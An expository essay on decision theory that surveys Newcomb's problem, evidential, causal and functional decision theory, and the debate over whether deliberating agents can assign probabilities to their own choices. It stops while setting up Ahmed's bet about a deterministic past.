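# Predicted choices and open options in decision theory

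## Open options, predictors and consistency: the basic ideas

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. In most of the problems it studies, nothing depends on her choice until she has acted. A smaller family of problems adds a predictor, which can be a person, a machine or anything else that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on that forecast before she chooses. The predictor may put money in a box, offer a rescue or pay for an intention. By the time the agent deliberates, the predictor has already acted, but she still has to reason as though several options were open to her. Philosophers disagree about which act is rational in these problems, and about what it means to call an act available when the predictor has already forecast, probably correctly, whether she will perform it.

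### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind comes from the physicist William Newcomb. Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. He asked readers to imagine a being that has never, so far as they know, wrongly predicted their choices, and that has often correctly predicted the choices of other people in the situation they are about to face.

The agent sees two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she finds. Earlier, the predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor forecast.

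| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor need not be perfect. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses R for the probability that the forecast is right, given the act the agent takes. He assumes for simplicity that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A predictor with a high R must therefore be accurate about both groups, which a good overall record does not guarantee. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing will be right 99% of the time but have no skill, since it is wrong about every one-boxer.

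Neal also requires that nothing the agent knows about herself give her a reason to revise R in her own case, a condition other writers often leave unstated. In an example he takes from a story, an oracle named Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Most advocates of every major theory would then tell her to take the visible $1,000 as well. This contestant is no longer facing Newcomb's problem, even if Cassandra is right 99% of the time.

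Writers disagree about how high R has to be. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 0.6. Neal, who defends two-boxing in realistic versions of the case, thinks many people would one-box even at 0.6. Many later writers assume 0.9.

### The two calculations

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. The value of an act A is

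V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(S & A)

where S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of a state given that the agent does A, and U measures how much she wants the outcome. If she values money in proportion to its amount, dollars can stand in for U. The two options then come out as

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

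When R is 0.9, the expected value of one-boxing is $900,000 and that of two-boxing is $101,000. The two values are equal when 2,000,000R = 1,001,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected value if R exceeds 0.5005, which requires a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand, but it rises slowly as the ratio between them shrinks. If the opaque box could hold only ten times what is in the transparent one, the threshold would be 0.55.

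Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. It exists in several versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. David Lewis's formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The probability of K is not conditional on A, and this is where the formula departs from the evidential one. Whatever the agent does in front of the boxes, she cannot influence a forecast that the predictor has already made. So let p be her probability that the opaque box is full, and hold it fixed across both options:

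EU(one box) = 1,000,000p

EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the values of p and R. Comparing the payoffs in each column of the table gives the same result without probabilities, since taking both boxes pays more under either forecast. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

However, dominance reasoning is reliable only when the act makes no difference to which state obtains. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a student reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about what counts as making a difference. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. The result raises the probability of heads on the next toss but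 does not help cause it. Causal decision theorists see one-boxing the same way, as evidence that the million is there but not a cause of its being there.

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent supposes that she has settled on it. By CDT's standards, only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. If the agent supposes that she has settled on taking both boxes, she expects the opaque box to be empty, so taking both gets her $1,000 and taking only the opaque box gets her nothing. If she supposes that she has settled on taking only the opaque box, she expects it to contain $1,000,000, so taking both would get her $1,001,000 instead.

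In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both theories. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. The predictor's model of her is one such place, so an agent who follows FDT takes one box.

### What it means for an option to be open

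All three theories compare options, which are things the agent could do, as she sees it while deliberating. "Could" has many senses, and Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, identifies the relevant one by comparing a person who has fallen out of a helicopter with a hiker at a junction. The falling person will hit the ground whatever he thinks, but whether the hiker turns left or right depends on her beliefs, her desires and the decision they produce. Schwarz proposes that an agent can do something if some decision available to her would bring it about, and that a decision is available if some variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. This does not require her choice to be uncaused.

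Schwarz also argues that a description of an option should not contain information that the agent lacks. Someone who is unsure whether the berries on a bush are blueberries or poisonous has the option of eating a berry from the bush. Describing this option as "eating a blueberry" would hide the risk she should weigh, even if the berries are blueberries. Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem has the option of taking the opaque box, but not of taking a full box, because she doesn't know whether it is full.

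Treating an option as open is an attitude an agent takes while she deliberates. Philosophers have variously described this attitude as a feeling, a belief, a kind of ignorance, and something closer to bookkeeping.

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, treats the presumption that an act is open as a pair of beliefs, and he too starts from a hiker at a fork. The hiker says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that as far as he can tell nothing is making him choose one of them. On Kapitan's account, an agent presumes that an act is open when he presumes both that he would do it if and only if he chose to and that no set of his own beliefs settles whether he will. In another of Kapitan's examples, Nadia walks into an ice cream shop knowing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it, but she does not regard this as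 open because she also believes that her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will stop her from choosing it.

Kapitan was arguing against philosophers, including Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen, who held that anyone who deliberates must take her choice to be undetermined. On their view, a determinist who deliberates contradicts herself. Kapitan replied that she can believe that whatever she does is already determined without believing of a particular option, such as turning left, that it is determined. Likewise, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes believes that the predictor has probably forecast whatever she will do, but as long as she doesn't know what the forecast was, her beliefs leave both options open. If the predictor told her the forecast and she trusted it completely, one of the options would no longer be open.

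Not everyone accepts that last step. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, compares several attempts to explain why people seem free to themselves when they deliberate. She distinguishes accounts of a feeling of freedom or openness, such as David Velleman's and Jenann Ismael's, from Kapitan's account, which concerns a belief. All of them identify a gap between the agent's evidence and her decision, but they locate it in quite different places. Fernandes, following Velleman, calls this gap epistemic freedom.

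Fernandes's running example is Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. According to Velleman, a decision is a belief about what one will do that makes itself true. People want to know what they are doing, so if Tamsin comes to believe that she will stay up, she gains a further motive to stay up, which may be enough to make her do it. The belief that she will go to bed would work in the same way. She can therefore adopt either belief knowing that it would turn out correct, and she mistakes this freedom to believe either thing for a power to do either thing. Ismael, whose view Fernandes groups with one of James Joyce's, holds instead that the decision is a belief about the decision itself, and that forming the belief makes it so, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. On this view, earlier evidence about what Tamsin will decide cannot constrain her, because the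 act of deciding overrides it. For Isaac Levi and Kapitan, Tamsin's options appear open partly because she does not know which one she will take.

These accounts differ on whether an agent can sensibly deliberate about a choice once she believes a prediction of it. Suppose a reliable informant tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, and she believes it. On Velleman's and Ismael's accounts, she can sensibly go on deliberating, but on Levi's and Kapitan's she can't, at least while she holds that belief in mind.

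Fernandes prefers the ignorance account and has two main objections to the alternatives. The first is that beliefs based on ordinary evidence can also make themselves true. If Tamsin's partner tells her that she is going to bed, and she goes because she believes him, she has epistemic freedom over a belief that she simply took on trust, which is the wrong kind of belief to explain why decisions in particular appear free. The second objection seems to me stronger in its general form, though its force is easier to see in an example.

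Tamsin's son, Carlo, has noticed that he gets whatever he expects from Santa. Tamsin finds out what he expects and buys it. Any belief he forms about his presents will be true, and he will have good grounds for it once he has formed it. But beforehand he has no grounds for expecting a toy bear rather than any other toy, and he would have none even if he knew what his mother does. If Carlo isn't entitled to believe what he likes, neither is Tamsin, so such an entitlement can't explain her freedom. Fernandes defends only a modest version of the ignorance account, on which the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility but may still assign it a probability. An option-credence is the probability that a deliberating agent assigns to her taking an option. Levi denies that she can properly have any option-credences.

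In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on FDT, explains openness by describing a simple planning program. The program starts from an initial state and labels other states "reachable" as it finds ways to get to them, until the goal has the label. Actions must carry the label from the outset, or the program would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains do something similar, and that "I could do that" is how the label feels to the person who has it. Even a fully deterministic planner needs the label, because it can't skip ahead to the output it is bound to give. It has to work out what would follow from output A and what would follow from output B before it can return the better one.

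In a companion essay, *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces the feeling of freedom to this label together with not yet knowing what one will decide. An option can keep the label even when the agent knows she won't choose it. A man at the edge of a cliff may know that he will not jump, though he would if he wanted to. Jumping keeps its label in Yudkowsky's planner, but for Kapitan it is closed because the man's beliefs settle the matter. Some predictors let the agent see the forecast before she acts, and a sense of "open" that required ignorance would leave her with nothing to deliberate about. A sense closer to the label is therefore more useful. To treat an option as open is to reason as if one may still take it or leave it, regardless of what anyone has predicted or what earlier events have already caused.

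### How a choice can matter before the act

One-boxers usually find the million and two-boxers usually don't, although the predictor filled the boxes before any of them chose. Something connected with the choice affected the contents in advance. This can happen in three ways, which give an agent quite different reasons for choosing.

An earlier trait or intention may cause the forecast. Suppose that the predictor examines the agent on Monday, finds that she firmly intends to take one box on Friday, and fills the box on Tuesday. Her intention caused the money to be there, but her act did not, since the million would still be in the box if she fell ill on Thursday and never came. Causal decision theorists accept this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time but irrational to one-box when the time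 comes. Neal insists that participants have ample time to think after the boxes are full because earlier thinking might influence the forecast, in which case EDT and CDT need not disagree.

A single state may cause both the forecast and the act. In the standard example, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who applies the EDT formula as it stands will not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though more elaborate versions of EDT permit smoking. An agent who follows CDT will smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause would be the agent's decision situation, her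 whole state of belief, desire and intention, which the predictor reads and which later causes the act.

The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem are less similar than they look. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one to give up smoking, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first and refuses the second, because committing to one-box changes what the predictor will find when it examines her, while no commitment about smoking changes the lesion. So besides knowing that a common cause exists, we need to know whether the agent's own reasoning can affect it and whether there is still time for it to do so.

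The remaining possibility is that the forecast and the act both follow from the same procedure, without either causing the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of what is on the other. The inference would be just as good without a shared history, for example if humans had built one calculator and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently had built the other. By contrast, if two calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris.

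They apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who reason in the same way and choose in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Twins who follow CDT both defect, because defecting pays each of them $1,000 more whatever the other does, and so they get $1,000 each. If they follow FDT instead, each asks how the reasoning they share should conclude, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000.

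This is the most contested of the three. If a procedure is deterministic, it is logically impossible for it to give a different output on the same input, just as it is for 6288 and 1048 to have a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of reasoning about such impossibilities exists, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They think the difficulty is technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still deny that an agent should credit her own choice with what her twin does.

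None of the three requires the act to affect the past. Traits, intentions and common causes come before their effects, and where two systems run the same procedure, neither acts on the other. Nozick explicitly set backward influence aside, and Neal likewise excludes a predictor that sees the future directly. Neal mentions a paper by J. H. Schmidt that treats a highly accurate predictor as a case of backward causation, but Neal finds no backward causation, in the ordinary sense, in the scenario it describes.

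### Policies, plans and two kinds of consistency

Because the predictor acts first, it often makes sense to assess the agent's policy and not just her single act. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation she might meet (formally, a mapping from observations to actions). Suppose that both boxes are transparent. One policy is to take both boxes if the million is there and only one if it is not. Neal observes that no predictor can be right about a person with this policy, since each forecast leads her to do the opposite. Under the reverse policy, taking one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, either forecast comes true. A forecast that remains correct after its effects on the choice are counted is called a fixed point, so the first policy has no fixed points and the second has two.

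Plans over time bring in two standards that are easy to confuse. Dynamic consistency is carrying out later what one planned earlier, when nothing unforeseen has happened. Reflective consistency is a property of a way of deciding: it would not, by its own standards, choose to replace itself. An agent who follows CDT can have dynamic consistency without reflective consistency:

- On Monday, before the forecast, she foresees that she will take both boxes on Friday and plans accordingly, and on Friday she takes both.
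- Also on Monday, someone offers her a drug that would make her a reliable one-boxer before the predictor examines her, and by her own causal standards she should swallow it.

She would have kept to her plan but would still have been glad to become a different sort of agent. An agent who plans only what she expects to do anyway can easily be dynamically consistent.

Yudkowsky and Soares put great weight on reflective consistency and expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They object that CDT does not, since an agent who follows it should stop using it for future dilemmas of this kind but keep using it in any already under way. They call this temporal inconsistency, which is fair if the comparison is with the plan to one-box that the agent would have made on Monday if she could have held herself to it. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess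 and Joyce, accept the result and see nothing irrational in it.

It is harder to say how much the test proves. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can always construct a problem that rewards a bad theory. For example, a predictor might pay only those agents who choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Anyone who expected to meet that predictor, including an agent who follows FDT, would have a reason to adopt that rule. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a problem is unfair because it pays people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it expects them to do. Reflective consistency is then a reasonable demand only across fair problems, and a causal decision theorist who thinks that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality has little reason to agree with them about which problems are fair.

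## Betting on one's own choice

You can find out how strongly someone believes it will rain by offering her bets on rain and seeing which she takes. Bets on what she is about to do are harder to interpret, because she can make sure she wins them. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what this shows. Some conclude that a deliberating agent has no option-credences, so she cannot treat her options as open and also say how likely she is to take each one. Others conclude only that betting is a bad way to measure such credences.

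In this case, the agent predicts her own choice. Her prediction depends on inclinations that are still forming, and each step of her reasoning may change it. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, makes its prediction before the agent starts thinking.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Isaac Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" expresses the view that the two attitudes conflict. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two readings of it. According to the weak thesis, an agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among. According to the strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, she assigns them no probabilities at all. Even the strong thesis allows her to assign an act a conditional probability.

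Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that the weak thesis is false as worded. Someone choosing between tea and coffee may be certain that she will have one or the other, and that is a prediction about her choice with probability 1. Levi calls this a quibble and cares more about a second point, that something can have probability 0 without being ruled out. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads would settle at one half with probability 1, but it is possible that it would not. An agent could likewise give an option probability 0 and still take it seriously. The weak thesis that Levi accepts therefore says only that she must regard each option as a serious possibility. Once she is certain that she won't do something, it is no longer an option for her.

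If the strong thesis is true, it spreads. Let E be any event that the agent thinks more likely if she does A than if she doesn't. The probability calculus then gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)]

In Newcomb's problem, let A be taking one box and E be that box containing the million. If the predictor's R is 0.9, then P(E | A) is 0.9 and P(E | not-A) is 0.1. An agent who assigns a probability of 0.3 to the box being full must then assign a probability of (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25, to taking one box. So if she can't assign a probability to her own choice, she can't assign one to the box being full either.

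This is a bigger problem for some theories than for others. EDT's formula needs only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, and Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have those without assigning probabilities to the acts themselves. The dominance argument for two-boxing is also unaffected, but Lewis's formula for CDT needs a probability that the box is full. Levi goes further and denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. On his reading, the story gives the probability of each choice given the forecast. Deriving the probability of each forecast given the choice requires unconditional probabilities for the forecasts, and these commit the agent to option-credences. The objection has less force against Neal's version, where R is already conditional on the act.

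This also affects game theory, which commonly assumes that all the players know that all of them are rational. Each player then knows that she herself is rational. If she can also work out which moves are rational, she knows that she won't make any irrational ones. Rabinowicz thinks that most results survive if each player believes only that everyone else is rational, and so on for beliefs about beliefs. Levi replies that someone should check whether they do.

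### Why a bet on A changes A

A bet has a price, which the bettor pays, and a stake, which she collects if she wins. Suppose an agent would pay at most $90 for a bet that pays $200 if it rains, and would sell the same bet for no less than $90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on the traditional view this is her degree of belief in rain. This way of measuring belief works only if the ratio of price to stake stays the same when the stake changes.

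Spohn argued that an agent's willingness to bet on her own acts does not show how likely she thinks they are. Suppose a trip to the cinema is worth $10 to her and a trip to the museum is worth $6. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she goes to the museum. The net gain of $5 would raise the museum's value to $11, so she buys the bet and goes there. If the bet instead cost $4 and paid $6, the ratio of price to payout would still be two thirds, but the net gain of $2 would raise the museum's value only to $8, and she would decline. Whatever the ratio, she takes the bet if the net gain is more than the $4 difference in value between the two trips and declines if it is less.

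Rabinowicz, whose reconstruction this follows, finds a gap in the argument. Buying the bet makes sense only if the agent is sure that she would then go to the museum. She could be sure of that if she were certain that she always chooses rationally. But an agent who has that certainty and can do the calculation already gives one of her options probability 1, which the weak thesis forbids. Rabinowicz therefore offers a more careful version, in which the offer makes the visit more probable even if she thinks it only probable that she would go after buying the bet. Her betting rate is supposed to reveal a belief she already had, and it can't do so if the offer changes that belief.

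The careful version also seems to apply to a bet on whether she will visit the museum next month. This is a problem because most people on both sides, including Levi, allow an agent to predict her future choices. Rabinowicz considers a way round this, in which the agent knows that she will forget the bet as soon as she has accepted it. The bet is still in force, but it will give her no motive next month, so her attitude to it now can reflect her opinion of what she will do. This doesn't work if she chooses between the museum and the cinema at the same moment as she decides about the bet, because she has no time to forget.

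Levi's own argument combines the two decisions. The agent still prefers the cinema, and this time the bet is on the cinema, with a price of $50 and a stake of $50. She now has four options:

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema | $10 | $10 |
| Museum | −$44 | $6 |

The bet can't make her any money, but it costs her nothing if she goes to the cinema, which she prefers anyway. She is therefore willing to pay any price up to the whole stake, so her betting rate for the cinema is 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will go to the cinema. By Levi's weak thesis, the museum is then no longer an option.

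The same reasoning applies to every choice. Only the best options would ever be available, so a theory of rational choice could never rule out an available option. Levi considers this fatal to any such theory and gives up option-credences to avoid it. He does not claim that they are incoherent. An agent may form an opinion about what she will do while deliberating, but he calls it a "useless epiphenomenon" because she must not use it to calculate the value of anything.

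Rabinowicz objects that wanting a package is different from wanting each of its parts. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he doesn't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, the agent may want to go to the cinema with the bet in her pocket and still refuse to pay $50 for the bet alone, because she might end up at the museum. Levi answers that there is no room for this doubt, because the package is one of her options and choosing an option is enough to bring it about. On his view, an agent who looks at the bet "on its own" and wonders where she will end up has stopped deliberating.

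Levi seems to be right about the package, but he concedes that the betting rate of 1 comes from the agent's control over the outcome and does not measure her confidence. He and Rabinowicz therefore both accept that ordinary bets on current options fail to measure belief. They disagree about whether there is any belief to measure. For Rabinowicz, a probability is the strength of a belief, and betting is only one of the things that beliefs lead people to do.

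Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would reveal option-credences in principle. The agent commits to a bet that she will go to the cinema, at a fixed price and stake, without knowing whether the other party will make her buy the bet or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the commitment gives her no reason to go to the cinema or to stay away. Suppose her credence is 0.7 and the stake is $100. Buying at price C is worth 70 − C to her, and selling is worth C − 70. If she judges the commitment by the worse of these two values, as one rule for choosing under uncertainty recommends, she accepts it only when C is exactly $70, which matches her credence. The result depends on that rule, and under Levi's own rule for such cases, she would decline. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant about what a betting partner will ask of them. If the agent suspected that she would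 have to buy, she would again have a reason to see the film.

### A ban on circular reasons

One can reach the strong thesis without mentioning bets. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) compares an agent whose reasoning starts from her own choice with a sentence that describes its own truth, such as "this sentence is false". He proposes that an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act but not to her choosing it.

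He illustrates this with Eve, whose friend Clive wants to borrow $1,000. Refusing is worth 0 to her. Lending is worth 13 if he repays her with interest as he has promised, 7 if he returns only the loan, and −16 if the money is lost. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so lending has an expected value of 8.9. A forecaster with an excellent record then gives her probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Eve gives the forecaster's figures a weight of 0.8 and her own a weight of 0.2, which lowers the expected value of lending to −0.86, so she should refuse.

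But Eve will immediately have a reason to regret either choice, because the forecaster has also predicted that she, being kind, will lend the money anyway. If she refuses, the prediction fails and the forecaster deserves less weight. At a weight of 0.7, lending is worth 0.36, so she should have lent. If she lends, the prediction comes true, the forecaster deserves more weight, and she should have refused.

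Gaifman's solution is to exclude the second prediction from Eve's deliberation. The prediction is still a legitimate statement and will count towards the forecaster's record later, but Eve can't rely on an expert in making a choice and also use that choice as evidence about the expert. Without this circular reasoning, she refuses. The ban also covers option-credences, since any estimate of how likely she is to choose an act refers to her choosing it. Gaifman derives both Levi's view and Spohn's from this ban. Like Levi, he allows an agent to have such credences, provided they don't affect her decision.

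He allows one exception. Someone may go to the airport to meet a friend who needs no help, so that the friend will know he chose to come. His choice is then part of his reason for going, but only as something for the friend to believe.

The principle also rules out the reasoning that leads psychological twins to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Gaifman rejects that reasoning as circular and self-undermining, because once a player concludes that her twin will cooperate, she does better by defecting. A follower of FDT would reply that neither twin can have this second thought without the other having it too. Eve's case makes the principle attractive because her reasoning never reaches a stable conclusion, but the twins' reasoning does if they are allowed to finish it, so banning it requires a further argument.

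### What option-credences could be for

Spohn has a simpler reason for doing without option-credences, which is that they have no work to do. The agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz offers three answers:

- Being useless is not the same as doing harm. At breakfast the agent may have had good evidence that she would choose the cinema in the evening. When the evening comes, she still has that evidence and remembers what she concluded from it, so it is odd to say that the conclusion must disappear because she has begun to deliberate.
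- Option-credences can save effort. If an option looks unattractive and she is unlikely to take it anyway, she can spend less time thinking about it.
- They help to explain why some deliberations are unstable. As the agent leans towards an act, she becomes more confident that she will do it, and this may change how good the act looks, as happens with choices that shift when they are expected.

Spohn told Rabinowicz privately that the last two answers rely on treating decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate. He thinks decision theory is quite unsuited to that task and doubts that anyone has an adequate theory of deliberation. If he is right, decision theory can compare options without any option-credences, and the uses Rabinowicz has found for them belong to psychology. The first answer is unaffected, since it concerns what a rational person may believe.

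James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, agrees with much of this but considers option-credences indispensable. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out his position in detail. Joyce accepts that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning and that option-credences do nothing to justify an act, but he needs them to explain how a decision causes the act.

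Joyce first separates an act from the decision to perform it. An agent who thinks that going to the cinema is under her control is certain that she will go if she decides to, and that she won't if she decides against it. All her evidence about whether she will go is therefore evidence about what she will decide. In the right conditions, her beliefs about what she will decide make themselves true. For example, the cinema and a museum may at first look equally good to her, and she may be equally confident of deciding on each. As she remembers how much she liked the director's last film, she becomes more confident that she will decide on the cinema. When she becomes certain of it, she has decided. According to Joyce, this is not wishful thinking, as it would be in most matters, because each increase in her confidence supplies the evidence that supports it.

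Joyce infers that a rational agent may, while deliberating, ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. He calls this evidential autonomy, and limits it to acts she is deliberating about now and thinks depend only on her decision. Fernandes's example of Carlo's presents raises the question of why the agent should form one self-fulfilling belief rather than another. Joyce can say that the agent's preferences settle which belief she forms. But preferring to see a film isn't evidence that one will see it, unless one already expects to act on one's preferences.

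Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. They compare Joyce with Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would choose. They picture Ramsey's agent with a bank of on-off switches, one for each gamble. Her settings reveal how strongly she believes various things about the world. They can't reveal how strongly she believes she will turn on a given switch, because a bet that she will is just an extra prize for doing so. Ramsey held that what one is about to do is not an "intellectual problem", since one is making something true rather than finding out whether it is true.

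Ramsey would say that an agent forms an intention and, because of it, comes to believe that she will act. Joyce counts the intention as a kind of belief even while it is forming. On either account, while she deliberates, what she already knew about her habits does not settle for her what she will do. Liu and Price conclude that evidential autonomy and the crowding-out thesis are the same thesis. They also show how easily one can produce option-credences by changing what counts as the agent. If she has a phone that predicts her behaviour from her shopping and restaurant bookings, and we treat the woman and the phone as a single system, that system has a credence for everything she might do.

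This explains much of the disagreement, but not Rabinowicz's point about breakfast. The agent predicted her evening from her own past behaviour without a phone, and it remains unclear why she should give up that opinion.

### Gaps in belief

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues against the thesis from the standpoint of probability theory. He groups the arguments for it by whether they concern agency, vacuity, betting or decision theory, and rejects them all. He also maintains that the thesis has unacceptable consequences, because it leaves rational people with gaps in their credences. Several standard principles do not allow for such gaps.

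In one of Hájek's examples, you think in the afternoon that you are 50% likely to choose red wine with dinner, and you know you will be deliberating about it at seven. If the strong thesis is true, your credence will vanish at seven and come back when you have chosen. Bayesians hold that credences should change only in response to evidence, and no evidence made this one vanish. They also commonly hold that your present credence should equal the credence you expect to have later, but you expect to have none at seven. In another example, Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will be worried if and only if he chooses Iraq. If the strong thesis is true, he can have no opinion about how likely she is to be worried.

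His other objections concern the difference between an agent and an onlooker. Suppose you know a great deal about somebody's options and have formed a view about what this person will do, and then you find out that the person is you. It would be strange if your view disappeared at that point. You also know more than any onlooker about what you want, so you should be better placed to predict what you will do.

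Liu and Price (2019) reply in a second paper, *Heart of DARCness*, that gaps like these are common. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident at noon that the butler did it. Over lunch she learned something important, and she is still thinking it through. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she hasn't arrived at a new one. Anyone who takes time to update her beliefs will have such gaps, and deliberation is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do. This shows that gaps are normal in people. But Hájek's principles describe an idealised agent who could update at once, and the comparison with Miss Marple doesn't show that such an agent would have gaps.

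Liu and Price have a deeper argument, which does not depend on how fast anyone thinks. It starts from what philosophers call transparency. If you ask someone whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she tries to remember her state of mind, but if you ask whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window. She answers the question about her belief by answering a question about the weather. Liu and Price rely on Richard Moran, who explains that a person can learn about her own mind by observing it, as she would observe somebody else's, or by making up her mind, and that the second way replaces the first while she is deciding.

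Liu and Price apply this to a guest in a boarding house whose landlady asks at breakfast whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. He answers the first question by deciding, and while he is deciding, the second amounts to the same question. He could answer it another way only by treating himself as a stranger whose breakfast habits he had studied. In reply to Hájek, Liu and Price say that a deliberating agent does have a special source of knowledge about what she will do, namely her own decision, and that using it excludes the kind of evidence an onlooker would use. They defend a narrower claim than the strong thesis. The guest may keep a record of his earlier predictions, or carry a phone that makes new ones, as long as neither makes the decision for him.

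In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks that Hájek defeats the arguments he discusses but misses why people find the thesis appealing. In her main example, taken from Berislav Marušić, you are wondering whether to train for a marathon, and you have kept about 30% of your past resolutions to exercise. Believing that you will see the training through goes against your evidence, but if you believe that you probably won't, it is hard to see how you can sincerely resolve to do it. People nevertheless marry and give up smoking, and many of them aren't deceiving themselves.

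Vavova then changes the example so that you are sure to keep up the training but can run only if you win a place in a lottery, and your chance of winning is 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but you should regard them differently, because you can decide to keep training but not to win a lottery. Vavova says that treating the training like the lottery is therefore a mistake about the facts, and also a practical mistake, since it may bring about the failure you predicted. Hájek remarks that a bookmaker who predicts your behaviour doesn't insult your agency. Vavova replies that the bookmaker does ignore your agency, but that this is harmless because the bookmaker isn't trying to decide what you should do.

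You should not ignore the evidence either. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can avoid trying in a stressful month and arrange support. Vavova therefore concludes that deliberation complicates prediction without crowding it out. She is tentative about how confident you should be that you will fail. Perhaps you are allowed a lower credence in failure than the known chance of it, which would break a widely accepted rule that the two should match. Or perhaps you should trust the statistic less when the outcome is up to you.

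Vavova's examples are less of a problem for Levi than they might appear. Training for a marathon takes months of later choices, and his thesis allows an agent to predict those. Vavova grants that she has little to say about easy choices, such as which wine to drink. In such cases little separates deciding from doing, so the strong thesis fits them best.

### Bets on what fixes the choice

In all the bets so far, the agent wins or loses by what she does. Arif Ahmed has devised a bet about the remote past, which she can do nothing about. The agent is certain that the world is deterministic, meaning that its state long ago, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens later. Let P be the proposition that this past state was such as to make her take Bet 2 today. She has to take one of two bets on P:

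| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

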